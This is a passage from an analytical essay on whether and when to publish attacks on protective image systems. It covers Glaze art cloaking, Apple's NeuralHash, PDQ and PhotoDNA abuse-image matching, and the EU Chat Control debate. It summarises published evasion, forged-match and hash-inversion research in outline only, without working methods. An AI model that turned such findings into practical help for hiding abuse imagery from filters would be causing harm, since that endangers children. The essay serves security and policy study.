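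Glaze's makers wrote that cropping, compressing or resizing a picture would not break the protection, and 93% of the artists surveyed in their own study rated it successful. They also warned that Glaze was "not a permanent solution", since a future method might defeat it and expose art already posted. They kept the source code private to make attacks harder.

People began looking for ways around Glaze soon after its release in March 2023. The company Spawning claimed in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had bypassed Glaze in under an hour, and it shared its findings with Glaze's makers. Spawning was promoting its own system for opting art out of AI training, a different approach to the same problem, so its claim warrants some caution.

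In late 2023, researchers published IMPRESS, an attack on Glaze, and gave Glaze's makers their paper and code. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*.

Carlini and three co-authors published a more serious attack in June 2024. They tested Glaze and similar tools and found that simple, widely available methods, including ordinary software for enlarging images, removed much of the protection. They then asked people to judge the imitations, and concluded that an imitator could easily bypass every tool they had tested. They argued that small changes to images could not reliably protect artists, and urged people to look for non-technical solutions.

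The makers of Glaze received a draft before publication so that they could check it for errors, but Carlini did not offer to wait for a fix. Artists can't update copies of their pictures that other people have saved, so an imitator can download protected pictures now and wait for someone to break the protection. A new version of Glaze would not protect those copies. Carlini argued that with each day of delay, artists might post more work believing it was safe.

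VentureBeat reported that the tool had more than 2.3 million downloads by March 2024, about a year after its release. The number of artists using it must be smaller, since one person can download several versions.

The Glaze Project thanked Carlini and his co-authors for testing the tool rigorously and disclosing the attack responsibly before publishing it. The project's tests confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The project added that the attack often damaged the picture, especially faces and textured art. It later tested the attackers' code and acknowledged that this code produced better images than the project's first attempt to reproduce the attack. It also said it would release version 2.1 the same day, with some short-term changes to resist the attack.

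The two sides still disagreed about whether a tool like this is worth having. The project took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and rejected that view. It compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Artists would update the tool and treat their pictures again. Shawn Shan, one of Glaze's makers, made a similar comparison to firewalls in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, and said artists shouldn't "blindly trust" such tools.

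Carlini has the stronger argument about saved copies. A firewall update protects a company's network from then on, but treating a picture again does not protect copies that people have already downloaded. The makers are right, though, that temporary protection can be valuable. Some imitators will not save pictures for months in the hope that an attack appears, and an artist may keep some commissions in the meantime.

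Carlini goes too far in calling early publication "strictly better". Publication gave the method sooner to some imitators who would not have found it themselves. There may have been few of them, since the attack used ordinary tools and Spawning claimed to have found a bypass in under an hour. Still, publication did some harm to artists who had already posted their work.

In June 2025 the University of Cambridge (2025) announced LightShed, a method developed by researchers at Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio. It can detect and remove the changes that Glaze's companion tool, Nightshade, makes to an artist's pictures to try to corrupt models that train on them. The university publicised the work about two months before its presentation at a security conference in August, and said the researchers hoped to let artists know that such tools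 had major problems. As with Carlini's attack, the public warning was meant to help the people relying on the protection.

### Three invented examples

A little arithmetic shows when waiting helps. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a flaw causes 1 unit of harm a day before it is published, because a few attackers already know about it, and 10 units a day afterward. The maker needs 60 days to fix it. Publishing immediately would cause 60 × 10 = 600 units of harm before the fix is ready, compared with 60 × 1 = 60 if publication waits for the fix.

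Waiting is still better if the secret gets out halfway through. The harm is then 30 days at 1 unit a day and 30 days at 10, or 330 units in total. If the secret lasts the full 60 days, immediate publication would do less harm only if the publicity made the maker finish in under 6 days.

More generally, let s be the daily harm while the flaw is secret and p the daily harm once it is public. Let T be the number of days until the harm stops if the researcher waits, and U the number if the researcher publishes at once. Publishing at once is better when

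p × U < s × T.

If attackers already know everything, publication doesn't increase the daily harm, so any faster repair is a gain. If publication makes the daily harm ten times worse, the repair has to take less than a tenth of the time for publication to reduce the total harm.

Suppose nobody can fix the flaw and 100 new people start relying on the system every day. If the researcher keeps quiet for 90 days, another 9,000 people are exposed. Carlini makes this argument about Glaze, and it is a good one if attackers are certain to get the method eventually and a warning would keep new users away.

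The case for publishing promptly is weaker if the warning changes few artists' behavior. An artist who learns that Glaze is broken may post the same picture without it, because artists have to show their work to find customers. If only one in ten of 9,000 newcomers would keep their work offline, a prompt warning protects 900 of them.

Early publication can also harm people who already use the system. Suppose there are 50,000 of them, no attacker has the method yet, and publication harms every exposed person equally each day. Publishing 90 days early then causes existing users 50,000 × 90 = 4.5 million person-days of harm. Keeping 9,000 newcomers away outweighs this harm only if each would otherwise have suffered for more than 500 days. If only 900 stay away, the figure is 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. With Glaze, the harm to existing users was probably much smaller than in this example,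 because the attack was so easy to find.

For the last example, suppose again that there is no fix, but the people the system protects can't leave it. The harm continues until somebody replaces the whole system, which will take 3,000 days if the flaw stays secret. At 1 unit a day, secrecy leads to 3,000 units of harm. If publicity halves the time to 1,500 days, the total at 10 units a day is 15,000, five times as much. Publishing reduces the total harm only if it makes replacement more than ten times faster, in this case under 300 days.

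| Invented situation | Publish at once | Wait | Publishing at once is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker can fix the flaw in 60 days | 600 units of harm | 60 units of harm | Publicity cuts the repair to under 6 days |
| No fix, and 100 people join each day | No newcomers exposed, if all heed the warning | 9,000 newcomers exposed after 90 days | Enough newcomers stay away to outweigh the harm to existing users |
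| No fix, and nobody can leave | 15,000 units, if publicity halves the time to replacement | 3,000 units of harm | Publicity makes replacement more than ten times faster |

Besides publishing everything or telling nobody, a researcher can report an attack privately. If a private report also halved the time to replacement, without helping attackers, the harm in the last example would fall to 1,500 units. Private notice is therefore useful even when there is no patch, if the recipients can start building a replacement.

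### Which example fits abuse-image matching?

Evasion is most like the last example, because the children in the pictures can't opt out of the filter and a hash function is slow to replace. The argument for publishing therefore has to be that it makes platforms act sooner.

This also makes the usual 90-day deadline less attractive. If the owner of a hash function misses it, publishing the attack embarrasses the company somewhat, but children suffer most of the harm.

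The answer could change if attackers already know how to evade the filter. Publication would then add little harm, and replacing the filter even somewhat sooner would justify it. But successful evasions go unnoticed, so nobody can measure how much harm a secret flaw does each day, and a researcher who wrongly assumes that attackers already know about it will probably never find out.

Platforms can adjust the threshold or add another check, and these partial remedies may justify a fixed embargo for some flaws. Forged matches are more like the patchable example, because a platform can add human review without replacing the hash function.

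Leakage from hashes is more like the Glaze case, because people can choose whether to use Take It Down. At the 2025 rate, the service would receive about 32,000 submissions during a 90-day embargo. A warning should explain both the risk of using the service and the protection people lose by avoiding it, so that it doesn't scare them away from a service that would help them.

Carlini once kept quiet about a flaw in a system that its users could not leave. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he discovered that he could change other students' enrolment if they visited a web page he controlled. Combined with a flaw in the university's email software, this would have let him send everyone a message that withdrew them from the university as soon as they opened it. He did not disclose this publicly for four years, and believes his 2024 essay was the first time he had mentioned it in public.

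He considered this flaw very patchable on his own spectrum. But the system was old and its builders had left, so he expected a repair to take a long time. Students had to use the system anyway, and the attack would have been trivial once people knew about it. He concluded that publishing sooner would not reduce the harm.

The same reasoning supports keeping a working evasion of an abuse filter secret. Carlini could be confident that no other university would adopt Berkeley's ancient enrolment system, but new platforms do adopt existing hash functions, partly because the hash lists already use them. Those platforms need to know about a serious weakness before they commit to a function, and a researcher can tell them it exists without publishing the method.

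## What happened when attacks on abuse-image matching were published?

Researchers had fooled simple perceptual hashes by 2018, according to Hawkes and colleagues' list of attacks. Researchers have since attacked Apple's NeuralHash, Facebook's PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Enough of what followed is on record to check some predictions about publication, such as that the maker will fix the flaw or that offenders will adopt the method.

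### Apple's plan for iCloud

In August 2021 Apple announced in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) that it would look for known abuse images among the photographs customers uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compute a NeuralHash for each photograph, a string of 96 ones and zeros that a neural network derives from the picture, and compare it with an encrypted list from NCMEC and other child protection groups. If an account collected enough matches, Apple would check them with a different hash function on its own servers, and then people would look at low-resolution copies. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

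On 18 August a GitHub user called AsuharietYgvar published details of NeuralHash. Schneier (2021) noted in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that the code was already in iOS 14.3. Within hours of publication, somebody else had produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. The details and the collision were both public on the same day, and Apple had to defend itself through the press.

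Apple replied that the code was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant to keep this part of the system secret. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) also reported Apple's main defence, that the private check on its servers and human review would catch false matches. 9to5Mac added that a forged match would need a hash from the real list, which outside developers didn't have. That is less reassuring about offenders, who may already own pictures on the list.

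The server check was a sensible defence against forged matches, because it used a second hash function that attackers couldn't see, and they would struggle to fool both. It did nothing about evasion, since the server would never check an altered abuse image that failed to match on the phone. The blog Educated Guesswork identified only one main defence, keeping NeuralHash secret, which would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. Schneier complained that Apple didn't seem to have considered how an adversary would treat the system as a whole. He was right about evasion, but a bit unfair about forged matches.

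One collision is weak evidence of how easily someone can make a match on demand. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested this using a copy of NeuralHash taken from a Mac, with 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the abuse list. They tried to alter each of 10,000 other pictures until its hash exactly matched that of a dog photograph, and succeeded about 91% of the time. Some of the altered pictures had conspicuous patches of colour, but in many the changes were hard to notice.

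Their evasion results should be read with more caution. They changed the hash of nearly every picture, but they stopped as soon as one of the 96 bits had changed. As Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out, Apple's technical documents suggest that near matches would also have counted, so one changed bit might not have been enough to evade detection. A shorter paper by the same team, *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, has stronger evidence. In it, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues found that some edits available in any photo editor changed more than a quarter of the bits.

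The team contacted Apple to make sure the company knew about the problems, even though the system was not yet in use. The team does not give a date for this contact or describe a reply.

### Why Apple gave up the plan

Apple postponed the plan and announced in December 2022 that it had cancelled it. The privacy protest explains the decision better than the attacks do, although the attacks came before the decision.

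Hawkes and colleagues attribute the cancellation to a backlash from privacy groups. The protesters mainly worried that a government could pressure Apple or NCMEC into adding hashes of political pictures to the list, or that someone could break into their systems and add them. Phones would then search for those pictures. This objection would apply equally to a hash function that never made a mistake.

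In August 2023, Apple said that it could not have built the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". That explanation could include forged matches, but it fits the protesters' objections at least as well.

Apple also kept NeuralHash on its devices after cancelling the plan. It replaced the files on Macs around the end of 2023 without explaining why, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that the new version did no better on photographs of faces. The attacks did not lead Apple to remove the function, and there is no sign that they led to a repair. They did make Apple explain its safeguards in public and gave critics solid evidence that the matching was unreliable. They may also have contributed to the cancellation.

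Publishing the attacks probably did very little harm. Apple never switched the matching on, so there was no live filter to evade. The timing resembles that of Carlini's attack on the new encryption scheme, which he published while people could still decide not to use the scheme.

### A removal tool and its users

Unlike Apple's filter, NCMEC's Take It Down service was already running when Hawkes and colleagues studied it, and the people at risk were its own users. The service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023.

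The researchers' method of turning hashes back into approximate pictures took little computation, needing less than four days on a graphics card released in 2015. They called the results striking.

To measure resemblance, the researchers hashed the original and the reconstruction and counted the share of bits that agreed. For PDQ, the hash function Take It Down uses, the average was 55% when they measured with PDQ itself and 66% when they used a cruder hash. The hashes of two unrelated pictures agree on about half their bits by chance, so 50% agreement does not show that the attack recovered half of the picture's features, as the researchers argue it does. On PDQ's own measure, the average reconstruction was only slightly closer to the original than a random picture would be.

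The best cases were much closer, at 70% with PDQ and 97% with the cruder hash. The printed examples are more persuasive than the averages because anyone can see the resemblance. However, all the test pictures were celebrity portraits, and a model trained on such portraits can fill in a plausible face. An attacker would also need to obtain the hashes, for example by breaking into a platform that receives them.

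The present danger looks modest but could grow, because someone who stole the hashes could keep them and try again with a better model. Users cannot take back a copied hash.

Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023. They explained that their results contradicted the website's assurance that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash, and offered details of a safer design. When they published, they had received no reply and the website had not changed.

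Hawkes and colleagues' design would use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A platform would learn a user's hash only if it already held a matching picture. NCMEC could not have installed this immediately, because they knew of no existing protocol that suited the service and planned to develop one. But NCMEC could have corrected the inaccurate promise on its website in an afternoon.

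Their advice was to think carefully before reporting a picture that may never appear online. A teenager whose blackmailer is threatening to post a picture could still report it under that advice, but would have to weigh two risks while frightened. The site did not make that easy, because its fuller explanation of how the process worked disappeared after about 15 seconds.

### Collisions between unaltered photographs

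Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024), of KU Leuven in Belgium, looked for accidental false matches. They posted a preprint in November 2024, and a paper for the USENIX Security conference followed in 2026.

A 96-bit hash has 2^96 possible values, but collisions should appear long before anyone has hashed that many pictures. Any two pictures can collide, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of pictures. An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first collision after about 2^48 pictures, or 281 trillion. NeuralHash produced one after about 2^16 unaltered photographs of faces, or roughly 70,000.

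The explanation is that NeuralHash's bits are less evenly split between 0 and 1 when it hashes faces. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 half the time and doesn't depend on the others. NeuralHash came close to this when Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed pictures without people in them. When they hashed faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time.

If a bit is 1 with probability p, two hashes agree on it with probability

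p² + (1 − p)².

If a bit of the hash is 1 with probability p, the chance that two unrelated pictures share its value is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.68 when p is 0.8. Uneven bits therefore make collisions more likely, but on their own they would only have reduced the expected number of pictures needed to find one from 2^48 to about 2^43.5. The bits also tended to change together, so many of them added little new information. For faces, NeuralHash produced collisions about as often as an ideal 31-bit hash would.

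A set of 202,599 face photographs produced 12 false matches, while the same number of pictures without people produced none. Heavy blurring raised the number of false matches to 270, which matters because people who share abuse images may blur a face to hide an abuser's identity.

NeuralHash also missed about two thirds of the duplicates among the unblurred faces. That figure counts only exact matches, so a system that accepted near matches would have missed fewer duplicates but produced more false matches. For PhotoDNA, earlier researchers had claimed that thresholds between 150 and 175 would miss under 1% of copies and produce no false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a false match at a distance of 144, and miss rates far above 1% at both thresholds. They conclude that the miss rates for both functions are consistently above 20%, which slightly overstates PhotoDNA's rate of 17.8%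 at the looser threshold.

The researchers notified Apple and Microsoft. Apple reproduced every result, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking for solutions. Microsoft began discussions with the researchers, who confirmed that their PhotoDNA results held for the version in use. The researchers describe the notice as timely but give no date, so it is unclear whether the companies heard before the preprint appeared. They report no completed fix from either company.

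This attack was fairly safe to publish. An offender learns that some copies go undetected, but not how to make a particular picture go undetected. Platforms deciding how much to trust a match are best placed to use the finding.

### The white-box attack on PhotoDNA

In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel posted a preprint of their white-box attacks on PhotoDNA. The attacks evade detection, forge matches and recover rough shapes from PhotoDNA's hashes.

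The team coordinated with Microsoft, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version in use. CyberInsider says specific details stayed private for safety reasons, and it reports no fix.

This confirmation is useful to platforms because it shows that the attacks work on more than an old leaked copy. It also gives offenders reason to think an attack might be worth the effort. On balance, the confirmation seems worth making, since a platform that wrongly thought it was safe would have no reason to add another check.

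### Why the error rates can't be compared directly

People on different sides of this argument quote very different error rates for PhotoDNA. The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2023 that false positives were at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured rates of 0.001% and 0.03%, depending on the threshold, and cite the 0.12% that Meta reported for its own matching. These rates are not directly comparable, because each is a different kind of error divided by a different total.

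| Reported rate | Errors counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion (PhotoDNA) | Innocent images misclassified | Images, or possibly comparisons between images |
| 0.001% and 0.03% (PhotoDNA, tested on faces) | Photographs that falsely matched another in the same collection | All 202,599 photographs |
| 0.12% (Meta, 2024) | Items that Meta restored after an appeal | Items that Meta had acted against |
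| 0.54% (Google, 2024) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm | Items that Google's system had flagged |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace the figure of 1 in 50 billion to *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), testimony to a US House committee by Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA. They found no explanation there of how the number was derived. They also quote a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, which allowed at most one misclassified image in 50 billion. The same number was therefore first a design target and later an estimate "based on testing". PhotoDNA may have met its target exactly, but a published test would be much better evidence of that.

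The wording of the 2008 target suggests a rate per image. Testing that directly would have required well over 50 billion innocent images. A rate per comparison is far easier to test, because comparing a million innocent images with a million listed ones gives a trillion comparisons. It would matter a great deal if Farid had counted comparisons, but nobody has shown that he did.

At the stricter threshold, the Leuven test produced one false match. It involved two of the 202,599 photographs, which gives the published rate of 0.001%. Counted by pairs of photographs, the rate is 1 in 20.5 billion comparisons. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of its target by many orders of magnitude. If the target was per image, they are right that the gap is enormous. If it was per comparison, PhotoDNA missed it by a factor of about 2.4 at this threshold, based on a single error,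 and by a factor of nearly 80 at the looser threshold, which produced 32 false matches.

Their false-match rate also grows with the collection, because each picture is compared with more others. They estimate that at the looser threshold, 16.1% of face photographs would have a false match in a collection of 100 million. A platform compares each upload only with the list, and NCMEC's has about 12.1 million hashes, so the 16.1% is not an estimate of how many uploads it would flag. Their estimates for 10 million images, 0.05% at the stricter threshold and 1.6% at the looser one, are closer to a platform's situation.

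Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) covers private messages involving users in the European Union. In 2024 Meta acted against about 1.5 million images and videos. Users appealed over 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 0.12% of the total. That rate excludes mistakes that users didn't appeal. More importantly, Meta did not publish how many images it scanned, so the error rate per scanned image is unknown. If it had scanned a hypothetical 10 billion, 1,800 errors would be about 1 in 5.6 million. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call Meta's figure consistent with their own estimates, but the two percentages are of different totals and could be close by coincidence.

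Google's error rate is the share of flagged items that its reviewers rejected, 10 out of 1,834. It comes from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which warns that companies calculated their error rates in different ways. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate one.

### What a small error rate means at scale

Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. Rounding up to 10 billion images makes the effect of each possible error rate easy to see.

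| Assumed rate of false flags | False flags among 10 billion images |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion images | 0.2 |
| 1 in a million images (illustrative) | 10,000 |
| 1 in 50 billion comparisons, with 12.1 million hashes on the list | About 2.4 million |
| 0.05% of images, the Leuven estimate for faces at the stricter threshold | 5 million |

If the false-positive rate is 1 in 50 billion images, a company of this size would wrongly flag one image every five years. At 1 in a million, it would flag 10,000 innocent images a year alongside 26,000 abuse images, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong. Abuse images are so rare among ordinary uploads that a large share of flags can be wrong even when the filter is very accurate.

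The last two rows would mean that false flags outnumbered real ones by roughly a hundred to one or more, which doesn't match the companies' data. Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99% of what its hash matching flagged, though the sample is small and the system may not be PhotoDNA. So the Leuven test probably overstates false matches on everyday uploads, many of which contain no faces. Companies may also use stricter thresholds than the test did, which would make them miss more copies.

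A proper answer would require companies to publish how many images they scanned, how many they flagged and how many of those flags reviewers rejected. Microsoft has published the number scanned, and Google has published the numbers flagged and rejected.

### Have offenders used a published attack?

No source described here reports an offender using one of these published attacks to hide an abuse image or frame somebody. Nobody could have used one against NeuralHash, because Apple never launched the scanning system built on it. Offenders could have used them against PhotoDNA and PDQ, which platforms rely on every day.

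The absence of reported attacks is better evidence about forged matches than about evasion, because evasion triggers no alert. A forged match sends a harmless picture to a reviewer, who may wonder why it matched an abuse image. A campaign of forged matches would be hard to miss, but a few might pass as ordinary errors. Neither Meta nor Google reports what caused the errors it counted.

The number of items Meta acted against in the European Union fell from 3.6 million in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2024. Widespread evasion could explain the fall, but so could greater use of end-to-end encryption, since Meta scans only messages without it.

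False accusations have harmed innocent people even when no attacker was involved. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a father whom Google flagged over photographs of his naked toddler that he had taken for a doctor. New photographs would not have been on any list of known abuse images, so a classifier is a more likely cause than hash matching. The case shows how badly a false flag can hurt someone, but it is not evidence that anyone has forged one.

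Organisations that can legally hold abuse images could check directly whether offenders have used these attacks. They could use a different hash function to match seized pictures to their originals, then look for copies that the usual hash missed because of the small, deliberate changes these attacks make.

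## Does a proposed scanning law justify publishing flaws in abuse detection?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel explain in their ethics statement that they tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA because the European Union was considering whether to make companies scan private messages for abuse images, and they wanted to check the public claims about accuracy. They were writing for legislators as well as for Apple and Microsoft.

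The argument for publishing has four steps:

1. A legislature may allow or require companies to scan the messages of people whom nobody suspects of a crime.
2. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often the software flags innocent pictures and how often it misses abuse images.
3. Legislators rely on accuracy figures that outsiders have not confirmed.
4. Independent researchers should therefore test the software and publish the results before the legislature decides.

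The evidence for the third step is good. The European Commission gave Parliament Farid's estimate of one error in 50 billion, which no published test supports. Wilde (2026) adds in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that independent researchers have to test on substitutes because they cannot use the real database of abuse images. The fourth step is less secure because "the results" could mean an error rate or a working method for evading the filter, and a legislator has little use for the method.

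### Where the law stands

The Commission proposed the law, which critics call Chat Control, in May 2022. The Commission's version would let an authority order a company to scan users' messages for abuse images or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. The orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the scanning would have to happen on people's own devices.

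The European Parliament opposed scanning encrypted messages in November 2023. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, took until November 2025 to agree on a position that left scanning voluntary. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed dropping compulsory orders because of persistent concerns about rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the technology. Doubts about reliability therefore had some influence, though it is impossible to tell how much of that influence came from published attacks.

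Companies already scan voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament refused by one vote to extend it, and the EU reinstated it in July. It now lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. A person must verify a suspected case before the company reports it to the authorities, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

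Parliament, the Council and the Commission are still negotiating a permanent law. Tomas Rudl of the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) that a sixth round of talks had ended without agreement on private chats. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December. In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), Rudl wrote that Parliament would allow searches only of particular users, with a judge's permission, and only for known images. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the talks, reports that a leaked German cable lists at least nine governments that would go much further and let companies search for known images, new images and grooming.

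By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But on 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reports that the German Bar Association warned this could permit client-side scanning.

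### What the researchers' letters say about the attacks

Researchers have published five open letters on the proposal since July 2023, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed the newest one, according to The Brussels Times. Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* puts the number at 629. The signatories want the EU to adopt Parliament's position and scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

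The published attacks have made the researchers' case more specific. In September 2025, nearly 500 of them warned that even minor alterations could get an image past the best detectors, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* (2025). The signatories of the newest letter think the problem with detecting known images is worse than they had said, and they cite research on PhotoDNA, which more than 150 organisations use. According to F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*, they claim that such systems are easy to evade and that attackers could falsely accuse hundreds of thousands of users.

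Preneel signed the 2025 letter and co-wrote both Leuven papers, so some of this evidence comes from a campaigner. Outside checks make this less worrying. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple, which had no reason to exaggerate its own flaws, reproduced all their NeuralHash results. Their PhotoDNA error rates have less outside support, because the two researchers, not Microsoft, say the rates hold for the version in use. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft did confirm that at least some of the later white-box attacks affect that version.

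The claim about hundreds of thousands of false accusations is harder to assess. Forged matches on that scale could overwhelm a company's reviewers, and some companies might suspend accounts before anyone checked the matches. But the human review that current rules require should keep most forged matches from reaching the authorities.

People can also come under suspicion when the filter works correctly. Wilde reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 after somebody hijacked social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. A more accurate hash function would not have helped the account owners, because hash functions do not identify who posted the material.

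The evidence about false matches supports Parliament's version of the law better than the evidence about evasion does. If a hypothetical filter wrongly flagged one innocent image in a million, scanning 10 billion images would produce 10,000 false flags. If a judge allowed scanning of only 5,000 suspects with 2,000 images each, there would be about 10. Evasion is a problem for targeted searches too, because a suspect can alter his pictures to get them past the filter. It still weakens the case for scanning everyone, since the public would give up the same privacy for fewer detections.

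Attacks on hash functions reveal very little about searches for grooming or new abuse images, which are a large part of the current dispute. Wilde points out that testers can measure errors in hash matching because analysts have already classified the listed images. Nobody can assemble a representative sample of unidentified abuse images. The letter's warning about error rates of a few percent concerns this harder task. Wilde cites tests on seized material in which the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors' experimental classifiers had false positive rates of 5% to 7%. The prosecutors had tuned these classifiers to miss as little as possible, so the rates are probably higher than those of a system for scanning messages. But even a small fraction of those rates would be far too high for scanning everyone's private messages.

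### The case from child protection

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection uses hash matching to find abuse images on the web and have them removed. In *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, its director of IT answered the researchers' 2023 letter. The charity had more than ten years' experience with these tools and was using them to detect and remove tens of thousands of images a day. Its staff adapted when offenders tried to evade detection.

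The director objected, fairly, that the researchers demanded an "acceptable number" of errors without saying what that number was. But supporters of hash matching had already set a standard in 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid decided that suitable software should recognise at least 99% of abuse images and meet the one-in-50-billion limit on false positives. PhotoDNA missed far more than 1% of the copies in the Leuven test, although that test used celebrity portraits.

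The charity's experience is strong evidence that hash matching finds a lot of abuse material. It is weaker evidence about private messages, because an error there exposes a picture that the sender meant for one person. The number of images detected also does not measure how many went undetected.

The director also compared forged matches to false fire alarms, arguing that society punishes people who set off alarms for fun but keeps the fire service. This is a good answer to the worry that forged matches would waste police time. It is less reassuring for someone who receives a forged match, because they could come under suspicion in a way that a building's owner would not if a stranger pulled the alarm.

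The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, also rejects the researchers' case. Dan Sexton, its chief technology officer, has dismissed their technical objections as "misconceptions", according to TechRadar. In July Hannah Swirsky, its head of policy, said it would be a mistake to limit detection to individual suspects, given the scale of the problem. The foundation believes that matching against known images is effective and protects privacy. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, the foundation also supports stopping such images before people upload them to encrypted services.

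Swirsky's argument is the hardest for the researchers to answer. A search limited to suspects will miss offenders whom nobody suspects yet, and a hash match may be the first sign that somebody is an offender. Even a hash function with a poor error rate could do a lot of good in this way. Bicer (2026) reports in *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* that the Council similarly argues that voluntary scanning helps the police to identify offenders and rescue victims. NCMEC and Farid have also called for automated detection, including perceptual hashing.

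None of this justifies keeping the error rates secret. The Canadian director asked how the researchers could predict millions of errors a day when, by their own account, nobody had done an open and objective evaluation. That was a good question, and answering it requires published tests.

Wilde suggests that the law require the companies to run those tests, measuring how hash matching performs on unfiltered traffic and publishing the results regularly. This would inform legislators much better than experiments on celebrity portraits, and it would not teach anyone to evade a filter. The Commission's original draft already provides for regular checks of error rates on anonymised samples. The Council's 2025 version would instead have the Commission assess the technology's reliability within three years, which is late for legislators who have to vote now.

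### Does publication leave victims unharmed?

The Leuven ethics statement considers everyone the work might affect, following the Menlo Report, a guide to research ethics. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected innocent users to benefit from better safeguards, and companies to suffer mainly reputational harm. They concluded that their research does not harm victims, because it should not make the software miss more abuse images and is unlikely to make companies stop scanning.

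The first reason is convincing for the paper on natural errors. Measuring how often PhotoDNA misses a copy does not make it miss more, and the paper gives offenders no method for evading PhotoDNA.

The second reason is incomplete because it covers companies but not legislators. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hope that policymakers will consider their findings when proposing compulsory scanning. If that only prevents a new kind of scanning, victims keep the protection they have now. But the letters include broader demands. If the EU limited all scanning to suspects, companies would probably find fewer abuse images, and some victims would be worse off. This is a realistic possibility, since voluntary scanning of messages had no legal basis for more than three months in 2026. Nothing suggests that the Leuven paper caused that lapse.

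Publishing can still be right. Legislators may reasonably decide that privacy matters more than the lost detections, and they will decide better with accurate figures. But researchers who count a change in the law as a benefit to innocent users should also count the harm it does to victims.

The conclusion that victims are unharmed does not apply to the companion paper by Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. Its attacks alter a chosen picture so that PhotoDNA misses it, and they succeeded close to 100% of the time. An offender who could repeat them would make the software miss more abuse images, which is the harm that the statement on natural errors rules out. The researchers reportedly kept some details private, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

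The two papers also affect innocent users differently. The paper on natural errors warns them about mistakes that were already happening, while the paper on deliberate attacks shows how to cause such mistakes on purpose. Publishing the second paper could still be justified, but only if the benefits outweigh a real danger to victims. Informing legislators does not require publishing the full method, because a member of Parliament needs to know only that such attacks exist, how often they work and that Microsoft has confirmed at least some of them.

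### Secrecy on servers and on devices

Much of the debate confuses two kinds of scanning that differ in how much an attacker can learn. When a company scans on its own servers, it can keep the hash function secret because users never see it run. PhotoDNA's leaked code has weakened that secrecy, but a published explanation of how the function works would weaken it further.

Client-side scanning puts the hash function on every user's phone. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel argue that nobody can keep such a design secret. They consider it an open problem whether anyone can build a hash function that resists attackers who know how it works.

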